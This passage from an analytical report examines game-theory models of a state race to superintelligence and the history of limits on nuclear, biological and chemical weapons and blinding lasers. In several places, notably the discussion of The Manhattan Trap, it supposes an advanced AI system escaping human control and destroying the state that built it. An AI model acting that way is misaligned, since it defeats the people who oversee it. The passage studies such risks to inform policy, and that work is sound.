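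There are exceptions in which public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer. With µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, two teams run a 42 percent risk when all capabilities are public and a 56 percent risk when each team knows only its own. More teams can also make a race slightly safer. With µ at 4, enmity at 0.5 and private knowledge, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

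The result about information does not necessarily count against verification, which is so valuable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the teams here have no agreement to check. They learn how close their rivals are, not whether a rival has kept a promise. Inspectors may well reveal both at once, though, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities can also get in the way of building trust.

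The model assumes that no team can choose to stay out of the race and that a team's loss from a disaster cannot exceed the value of winning. These assumptions limit what the model can show about states, and later models relax one or both.

### Baseline or accelerated

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organization RAND, models a race between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that moves resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. This first mover gets a payoff of A, and the other country gets B, which is smaller but still positive because AGI will spread. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose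 c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

With invented values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, a country can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival follows baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 6 | 4 − c |
| **Accelerated** | 8 − c | 6 − c |

If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's expected prize by 2 and costs it c. The general condition for a prisoner's dilemma is

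(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When c is above that figure, the game becomes what RAND's researchers call a coordination game, which here is a stag hunt.

In the right-hand column, c appears in both cells, so it does not affect the choice. A country that is sure its rival will accelerate gains 2 by accelerating too, even if c is enormous, because the model assumes that acceleration by one country is enough to cause the full harm. Danger can hold a country back only if it thinks its rival might hold back as well. In the stag hunt with these numbers, staying at the baseline is the better choice if a country's confidence that its rival will do the same is above 2/c. A greater shared danger makes restraint possible and lowers the confidence it requires, from two-thirds when c is 3 to one-fifth when c is 10.

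In the repeated version, countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Let q be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. Until it does, countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI: u each if both keep to the baseline, v each if both accelerate, and t for a country that accelerates alone. Suppose they agree on the baseline and both accelerate for ever after the first breach. The agreement holds if

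c + (u − v)q/(1 − q) > (0.5 − x)(A − B)(1 − q) + (t − v)q.

The left side is the safety from c and the better returns in later rounds that a cheater gives up. The right side is what it gains in the round when it cheats, from a better chance at AGI and a higher interim return. The earlier numbers with c = 1 make a single round a prisoner's dilemma. If we also set u = 1, v = 0.5 and t = 2, the agreement holds only if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 41 percent. The agreement weakens as both sides come to think AGI is nearer, because there may be no later round in which to punish a cheater.

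In this model, accelerating changes who reaches AGI first but not when AGI arrives. If accelerating also brought AGI sooner, as one would expect, cheating would shorten the time left to punish it. Abraham and colleagues describe the model as mathematically neutral and do not estimate A, B or c, so they can say what would make the race a prisoner's dilemma but not whether it is one.

### When the dilemma becomes a stag hunt

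*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) argues that a moratorium on artificial superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, so the conclusion matches their employer's position. Anyone can still check the algebra, and the conclusion depends on the values put into the model.

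The model has four variables. The capability gap is how far the frontrunner leads the laggard. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where it makes no difference who wins, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. C is the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, and it can exceed 1. The fourth variable is technological uncertainty. Each state either races or pauses, and pausing removes all risk in the model. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

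A simplified case shows how the game changes as the harm from a catastrophe, C, rises. Two equal states, A and B, compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. A state that races alone is certain to win. If either state races, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses C. If both hold back, each has an even chance of reaching the prize safely later, so mutual restraint is worth 0.5 to each. The table gives A's payoffs.

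| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| **A races** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

A state gets more from racing alone than from mutual restraint if 0.85 − 0.15C is greater than 0.5, or C is below about 2.3. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, while at higher values of C it is a stag hunt. If C is 1, a state gets 0.70 by racing alone and 0.50 from mutual restraint, so it races. If C is 5, racing alone brings only 0.10, and restraint makes sense for a state that is at least 52 percent confident that its rival will also show restraint. If C is 10, the state needs to be only 27 percent confident.

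The switching point is very sensitive to the assumed risk:

| Chance of catastrophe from racing | C at which the game becomes a stag hunt |
|---|---|
| 1% | 49 |
| 5% | 9 |
| 10% | 4 |
| 15% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 0.7 |

Roussel's team took the 15 percent figure from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Surveys are a reasonable source for an example, but they measure opinion about a technology that nobody had yet built. A government whose advisers put the risk at 1 percent would be in a prisoner's dilemma unless it thought catastrophe was about 50 times as bad as victory was good. Some governments might think so, since catastrophe could include human extinction.

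The full model has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they face a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it has no other chance of winning.

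For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with an uncertainty of 0.1, one of the values the researchers chart, their formulas give Preemption if C is below about 1.6, Trust up to about 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. The simplified case has no Safe Harmony because a state that holds back against a racer is certain to lose. In the full model, such a state still has an 18 percent chance of finishing first, and if it does, its system is safe. Once C is high enough, that small chance of averting a catastrophe is worth more than a better chance of winning. If the frontrunner's lead is large enough that it would win 88 percent of the time if both paused, Subversion covers values of C from about 1.4 to 3.6.

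Greater uncertainty favours restraint. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the two boundaries for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. This variable measures how much luck decides the race, and cutting corners improves a state's odds less when luck matters more. The researchers describe it as doubt about whether ASI is possible at all, but in their equations one of the two states always wins. They also assume that a pause makes the eventual system perfectly safe. If a pause only halved the risk, restraint would be less attractive.

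How close states are to the boundary depends on what their leaders believe about C. Roussel's team argues that the perceived cost has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls, an international declaration and new government institutes for AI safety. This evidence is indirect, because a government can call a risk serious and still prefer taking it to losing the race.

### Whether a shared danger can stop a race

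Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the game is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, but they do not estimate C. Advocates of racing already believe that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. The paper derives three dangers from these beliefs. A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has reason to attack before the project is finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it if it escaped control. And whoever controlled such a system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which liberal democracy might not survive.

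In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. (The published table fits their description only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it is more than 11 percent confident that its rival will too, so they think even imperfect verification could be enough. They also expect outsiders to be able to detect an ASI project, though this depends more on the technology than on the game.

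The second danger, loss of control, is their strongest argument against racing. An advantage is decisive only if capabilities jump so fast that rivals cannot catch up, and developers would find it hardest to keep control during such a jump. It is therefore hard to argue both that states should race because ASI would be overwhelming and that ASI would be simple to manage. The danger to democracy matters a great deal to citizens, but it is weaker as a predictor of whether states will race, because autocrats have no democracy to lose and the leaders who would make the decision might themselves gain from a concentration of power.

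*The Manhattan Trap* itself gives an example in which fear of a rival leads a state to build ASI. Suppose US officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control if the United States builds ASI, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which they consider as bad as losing control. They will then build it, despite a 10 percent risk to human survival. If an agreement cut the chance of China building it to 5 percent, officials with the same fears would hold back.

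Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that no danger, however large, will stop states from racing once a race has begun. In this model one state leads by deploying AGI first and the other follows. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gets a prize V, less its costs, I. Otherwise both states lose D. If the follower gets nothing even when the system is safe, the payoffs are

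leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The term with D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them, and leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I. If the system is 85 percent likely to be safe and costs 0.1 to deploy, leading is better for any prize above about 0.12. But if D is 5, a leader expects a net gain only when the prize is above 1. Tan calls the range between those two values the suicide region, where states deploy even though they expect a net loss. Doubling D to 10 widens the region by raising its upper boundary to about 1.9 while leaving the lower one unchanged.

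Tan's calculation is correct, but it covers only half of the choice. Following means waiting while the rival deploys, and the comparison leaves out the case in which neither deploys. The cost of catastrophe also drops out of RAND's model once the rival has decided to accelerate. Tan notes that RAND's researchers describe the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's model takes the rival's acceleration as given. The disagreement is therefore about whether the United States and China can each still believe that the other would stop. The size of the catastrophe matters a great deal if they can and hardly at all if they can't.

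The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a plain-language version of the argument with a different premise, that states race because they regard defeat and loss of sovereignty as worse than catastrophe. Governments would have to hold this preference even for a catastrophe that left no states. In the simplified case, where losing is worth nothing, this premise would make C negative. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma without the need for the cancelling terms.

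Fear of catastrophe can even speed up a race. If a state thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, it sees an extra benefit in leading, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium equals D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. With D at 10, a state that gives its own system a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's an 80 percent chance gains an extra 1 from leading. Both states can believe their own system is the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

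Tan proposes to close the suicide region by making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, or by sharing the prize. A court could enforce either arrangement between firms in one country, but nobody can collect damages between states under anarchy, and a winner with overwhelming power would have little reason to keep a promise to share.

### What winning would be worth

Much of this depends on assuming that the winner takes everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that the case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma but argue that it exaggerates the gains. For example, spies could steal the winner's methods and make its lead short-lived. In the simplified case, if second place were worth half as much as first, mutual restraint would be worth 0.75, and the game would become a stag hunt once C passed about 0.7 instead of 2.3.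 If second place were worth more than 70 percent of first, the game would be a stag hunt even if catastrophe did no harm beyond the loss of the prize.

The opposite view depends on ASI being able to defeat a state with nuclear weapons, perhaps by finding its submarines and mobile missiles or by building an impenetrable missile defence. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) describe an illustrative scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 navies would have a century's worth of progress, and a new class of American missile submarines would face detection technology that would otherwise have arrived long after their planned retirement. The scenario is not a forecast, and none of the senior national security figures Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident of predicting how AI would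 change the balance of power. The paper lists how much AI will speed up military science and how fast capabilities will spread as unsettled questions.

James Fearon, whose model of armed peace appeared earlier, doubts that even ASI could easily overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report this view but note that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. A model of whether states will race needs the value that governments place on winning. The real value, which nobody knows, matters for whether they ought to race.

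Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that racing makes a rival more likely to race. The payoff tables rule this out because each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. Suppose instead that B has a 90 percent chance of racing if A races and a 10 percent chance if A holds back. With C at 1, where the table shows a prisoner's dilemma, A's expected payoff is about 0.32 from racing and 0.44 from holding back. The dilemma disappears even though the payoffs in the table haven't changed. It returns if A can race in secret or finish before B reacts.

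Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they attribute the idea of a race mainly to American politicians and companies. They present this judgement tentatively because it rests on what China says and does in public. The three risks they discuss are that the United States loses the race, that the race starts a war, and that humanity loses control of AI. If they are right about China, an American sprint could turn China into the competitor it was meant to defeat.

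### Sabotage

States may also interfere with each other's projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project, by means ranging from covertly sabotaging a training run to physically damaging data centres. Every state expects this response, so none makes the attempt.

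In the simplified case with C at 1, a state gets 0.70 by racing alone and 0.50 from mutual restraint. If sabotage would leave it with nothing, a 29 percent chance of sabotage is enough to make restraint the better choice. But if sabotage would only return it to 0.50, it loses nothing by trying, and even a 90 percent chance of sabotage will not deter it. A spoiled training run may be closer to the second case. To deter a state from racing, rivals would have to threaten lasting damage, which is also the kind most likely to start a war.

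*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, makes the simpler objection that the threat is not credible, because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Rendall's team thinks leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and finds it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless activity. Yet they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that a visible surge in a rival's AI might alarm a government just as much. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status is already disputed.

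*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each state sabotages the other, leaving both poorer than if they had cooperated. By contrast, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat sabotage as a threat that, if it works, keeps the peace without being carried out.

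Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from a breakthrough, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The finding on repetition is consistent with the result for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint is possible but not certain. Root also includes dangers that accumulate and that both countries share, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others. These could make it worthwhile to cooperate on preventing proliferation. Here too, a model that begins as a prisoner's dilemma can stop being one when the shared dangers are large enough.

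In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argued that accelerating the development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. In the RAND researchers' model, the cost of acceleration, c, includes the risk of war. If acceleration reduced that risk, that part of c would become a benefit.

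### More players, divided governments and partial slowing

Except for *Racing to the Precipice*, the models of state competition above have two players. Adding more players makes restraint harder. In the simplified case, mutual restraint between n equal states is worth 1/n to each, while racing alone still yields 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing alone therefore stops being attractive when C reaches 2.3 with two states, 3.4 with three and 4.3 with five. Each state must also trust all the others. If a state is 90 percent confident that each of four rivals will hold back, and their choices are independent, it can be only 66 percent confident that all four will. Roussel's team defends the limit of two by arguing that few countries have the computing power and talent for ASI. That defence will weaken if the cost of building such systems falls.

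Models that treat a country as one player leave out the people who make its decisions. Abraham, Kavner and Moon assume that governments direct the pace of development and leave out what individual firms do. Roussel and colleagues concede that a president facing an election every four years may favour policies that are bad for the country in the long run. A leader who would be blamed for falling behind, but would be out of office before any catastrophe, also faces a smaller C than the country does. Two leaders can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even when their countries are in a stag hunt.

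Treating racing and pausing as the only options is also too simple. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this some support, because the leader in its model can be more cautious the further it is ahead. But the model takes the size of the lead as given. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that an American government with a lead might not use it for safety. States could also keep going for a time and then stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this choice for firms in *Racing to Ruin* and note that the model may apply to states.

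Adding a third option can break an agreement that would otherwise hold. Suppose that C is 5 and that a state in the simplified case can also race carefully, with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 15. A careful racer beats a state that pauses but loses to one that races at full speed. Without this option, the game is a stag hunt, and a mutual pause worth 0.50 to each state is stable. With it, a state that races carefully while its rival pauses gets 0.70, so the pause breaks down. If both race carefully, each gets about 0.23, and neither gains by switching, since pausing would bring −0.25 and racing at full speed would bring 0.10. Mutual careful racing is therefore an equilibrium, as is mutual racing at full speed, which gives each state about −0.33. Both states would do better under a mutual pause than in either equilibrium, but neither would keep to it without some penalty for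 racing carefully.

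## Which military technologies states have exploited and which they have limited

Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and blinding lasers are among the best-known examples of restraint. But states researched all four before holding back at different stages, so none provides the one counterexample needed to refute the strong version of the exploitation argument.

| Weapon | Research | Fielding | Use in war |
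|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Many states, most of which stopped | Nine states have them; treaties capped the two largest arsenals until 2026 | Two bombs in 1945, none since |
| Biological | Several states; the Soviet Union continued in secret after a ban | Several states before the ban, and the Soviet Union after it | Japan in China, in the 1930s and 1940s |
| Chemical | Many states | Many states; the last declared stocks went in 2023 | The First World War and several later wars |
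| Blinding lasers | Several states | Very little | None confirmed |

Norms against cruel weapons may explain this restraint, but so may low military value, fear of retaliation, or the ability to verify that rivals were also holding back. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which covers cruelty, indiscriminate killing and the danger of destabilizing politics. They add that states that want a limit still need a clear rule, the ability to follow it and check that others do, and few enough parties to reach agreement. They think military value matters most. Most states have given up chemical weapons, but global nuclear disarmament remains out of reach even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible.

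### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with uranium mines, and inspect all countries. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. This was close to the worldwide enforcement that von Neumann later thought a ban would need.

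The two sides could not agree on whether controls or disarmament should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the control system was running, while the Soviet Union opened its territory and stopped its own project. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs destroyed before controls were set up, which would have left the United States disarmed and unable to check whether others were arming. The talks had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan, because Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

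The exploitation argument predicts the build-up that followed. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. It now has about 12,000. Some of the limits states agreed to were much narrower than their proponents wanted. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. The ban required inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

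From the 1970s the superpowers agreed to cap missile defences and long-range missiles, and in 1987 they banned a whole class of missiles. Both sides valued these weapons highly, so the treaties are better evidence against the exploitation argument than any ban on a useless weapon. But the treaties limited how many weapons each side fielded without stopping research, and they did not last. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* records a failed attempt to amend the treaty on missile defences to allow a small defence against rogue states or accidental launches. The United States then left the treaty in 2002. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, writes that the whole regime may be beyond repair, and blames domestic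 politics that punish compromise, new technologies, and contests among more than two powers.

States that gave up their nuclear weapons programmes are a harder problem for the argument. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. Sweden ended its programme in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Argentina and Brazil, which were rivals, ended their programmes and set up a joint agency to inspect each other.

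No single explanation covers these decisions. South Africa's security improved as the Cold War ended, and its white government may not have wanted to leave bombs to its successors. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection. A powerful ally can therefore provide some of the enforcement that anarchy is supposed to rule out, but only over states that depend on it. No country had that kind of power over the United States or the Soviet Union. In the 1990s, Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on its territory, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, but other governments may still conclude that giving them up was a mistake.

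Fear of retaliation explains well why nuclear powers have not used nuclear weapons on each other. It explains less well why the United States did not use them in Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, since both lost or abandoned wars there against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. A norm against nuclear use may have held them back, or their generals may have seen little point in using such weapons against guerrillas.

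### Biological weapons

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would end its biological weapons programme and destroy its stocks, keeping only defensive research. He did not wait for a treaty or a Soviet promise. His advisers regarded the weapons as slow, dependent on the weather and hard to control, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Poorer countries might also learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. On this reasoning, an already strong state can gain by giving up a technology, provided that its restraint helps to keep other states from developing it.

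The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate and signed the treaty, then greatly expanded its own programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

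This is the best historical evidence that at least one state will exploit a technology whatever it has promised. It also makes low military value a less satisfactory explanation for why the United States held back. The other superpower, which also had nuclear weapons and capable scientists, built an industry around the same technology that the United States had decided was hardly worth having.

This case gives less support to the rest of the exploitation argument. It is unclear whether the Soviet Union gained anything by cheating, since a secret weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. The United States suspected a violation by 1980 but did not restart its offensive programme. That is only weak evidence that rivals need not follow, however, because the United States learned the full scale of the Soviet programme only when the Soviet Union was collapsing.

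Lamberth and Scharre list biological weapons among those that states banned pre-emptively, but Japan had used them in China and several countries had developed them long before the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The convention still has no standing verification system. Such a system is hard to design because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, but Daley also attributes the lack of one to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls.

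### Chemical weapons

In a declaration of 1899, before anyone had used poison gas on a large scale, European powers restricted its release from projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters instead at Ypres in 1915, which, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, the wording technically allowed. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people during the war but did not decide the outcome. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 then banned the use of gas but not its possession. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would not bind them if an enemy broke it, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first.

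In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other's armies. Fear of retaliation seems to explain much of this restraint. States did use gas against victims who had little or no ability to respond in kind: Italy in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan in China, and Iraq in the 1980s against Iran and against its own Kurdish population. Norms alone cannot explain the restraint in Europe, given what else those powers did to soldiers and civilians, including the murder of millions with gas in German death camps.

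Retaliation can also end restraint. Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow, who examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Reciprocity was the key to compliance. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and "unilateral restraint is rare". Domestic institutions made democracies somewhat more likely to keep to a treaty after an enemy had broken it.

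States later destroyed the chemical weapons that had let them retaliate, which fear of retaliation cannot explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, banned possession and opened military sites and private factories to inspectors. Its members destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of declared agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. The weapons were easier to give up because they had low military value, since modern armies have masks and protective suits, and the large powers have more effective weapons. Verification also helped, because states could confirm that their rivals were destroying their stocks too.

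Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found its government responsible for another sarin attack in 2017. Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former Russian spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. The convention did not end chemical attacks, but these attacks did not lead the large military powers to rebuild their stocks openly. Under the exploitation argument, they would have done so if chemical weapons gave a real advantage.

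### Blinding lasers

Lasers are the only one of the four cases in which states agreed on a ban before most armies had the weapon. In 1982 Britain put lasers on warships to dazzle Argentine pilots, but apparently did not use them in action. By 1995 the United States was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale. That October, states adopted a protocol banning lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, and the United States cancelled its rifle-mounted laser the same year.

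Lamberth and Scharre consider the ban a success and credit its wording, which defines the banned weapons by their purpose rather than by power or other technical features that engineers might change. They also suggest that states find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces rely on it for defence. Both points are reasonable, but states gave up little, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. The protocol also lets armies keep lasers that find ranges, guide bombs or disable sensors, even if these sometimes blind people.

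Norms probably mattered more to the ban on blinding lasers than in the other three cases, because the Red Cross and other campaigners persuaded many people that deliberate blinding was especially cruel. Fear of retaliation probably also helped, since the lasers would have been cheap to copy and armies did not want their own soldiers blinded. Verification played almost no part, because the protocol has no inspectors. States may have kept the ban without inspections because the weapon was of little value to them, so the case is weak evidence of how they would treat a weapon they badly wanted.

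### Two features of technology that affect agreements

Four famous cases are a poor sample. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how a technology's civilian uses affect agreements to limit its military ones, other things being equal. They tried to cover every technology that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era, and found 24. They split some of these by period, which gave 29 episodes.

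Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by physical features, the overlap between civilian and military development, patterns of deployment, and how fast a state could convert the technology from one use to the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, while a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors need to look more closely when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

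Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Widespread use makes inspection riskier, because an inspector who enters a drone factory to look for one banned model may also learn about many other drones or about trade secrets. This extends the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model between catching cheats and helping attackers. Combining the two features gives four groups. The agreement counts below come from Vaynman and Volpe's list of outcomes.

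| | Niche | Widely integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets after 1970, early space technology: agreements in 2 of 2 episodes | Ships, aircraft, artillery, lasers and others: agreements in 16 of 16 |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology, early rockets and others: agreements in 3 of 6 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, later space and biological technology: an agreement in 1 of 5 |

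Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right group the dead zone. States there need intrusive inspections but cannot safely accept them, and the only agreement in the group is the Biological Weapons Convention. States can often manage when they face only one of these problems. They could rely on their own intelligence services to monitor warships, as they did between the world wars. They accepted inspectors for nuclear technology because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials complained in 1967 that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets from civilian nuclear plants, but they raised no wider military fears. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow check that they had no bomb.

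Two technologies moved between the exploited and limited groups, which makes them useful for testing the theory. In the early 1960s American satellites could find Soviet launch sites, but analysts could not tell the missile programme from the space programme because both used the same boosters and pads. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and remained on open pads. American negotiators dropped their demand for inspections, and the superpowers agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman had earlier attributed the agreement to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe instead stress that the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart.

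The superpowers agreed on an early limit on space weapons but failed to agree on later ones. In 1967 they agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. They did not require inspections because analysts could still tell a scientific satellite from a weapon. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the US space shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections would create an unacceptable risk of disclosing secrets.

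States reached agreements in 21 of the 24 episodes outside the dead zone and in only one of the five inside it. If the seven episodes without an agreement had been scattered at random, four or more would have landed in the dead zone less than 1 percent of the time. But most of that contrast comes from distinguishability. All 18 episodes with a distinguishable technology had an agreement. Among the other 11, states reached agreements in three of the six outside the dead zone and one of the five inside it, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the predicted direction about a third of the time. The case for integration therefore depends much less on the count than on archival records such as those from the anti-satellite talks, which do support it.

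Some of the classifications are also debatable. Vaynman and Volpe code both chemical technology and modern biotechnology as hard to distinguish, little integrated in armed forces and highly integrated in the civilian economy, yet they put only biotechnology in the dead zone. If chemicals belonged there too, the dead zone would include a technology covered by a treaty with some of the most intrusive inspections in the world. Heavy civilian use complicated verification but did not prevent it, as chemical companies could press for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets.

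An agreement does not always mean restraint. States made agreements about aircraft, artillery and machine guns and still exploited all three on an enormous scale. In three of the 22 episodes with agreements, the terms were imposed on defeated countries. Conversely, the superpowers never agreed to ban anti-satellite weapons, but Lamberth and Scharre count their limited deployment as tacit restraint.

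How Vaynman and Volpe chose their cases is the most serious limitation of their research when applied to the strong version of the exploitation argument. They included only technologies that states have used to arm themselves, so at least one state had already exploited each of them. Their research can therefore show when states manage to limit a weapon, but not how often they leave one undeveloped.

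### Technologies that nobody pursued

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects technologies that somebody seemingly had a large incentive to develop but did not. The group, which studies the future of AI, has investigated three cases in which concern about harm to others overcame the incentive: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. None of these is a weapon. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and land mines share one line in a longer list of plausible cases that the group has not investigated. Two other military items, a delay in nuclear research early in the Second World War and a project called Excalibur, are on a separate list that it has not investigated either.

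The three civilian cases still show that large benefits do not guarantee development. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and campaigners have nonetheless blocked even small experiments. In all three cases, social norms did much to hold back development, often backed by regulators who would take the blame for an accident but get no credit for a success.

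Those conditions are harder to find between states. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would face its national regulator, but no regulator has authority over a government that builds a weapon in secret. AI Impacts's best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical is the Soviet biological programme. Its main reason for doubt is that the benefits in these cases were spread so widely that perhaps nobody was strongly tempted. The temptation is greater with a military advantage, because the benefit goes mainly to the state that has it.

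Geoengineering is closely related to the climate control that von Neumann expected states to exploit. The United States exploited the weather on a much smaller scale from 1967 to 1972, when it seeded clouds over Indochina to make supply routes muddy, with uncertain results. In 1977 states signed a treaty against using environmental changes as weapons. Once again, states limited a weapon after it had seen some use and had not proved very effective.

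### Whether restraint covers only weapons of little use

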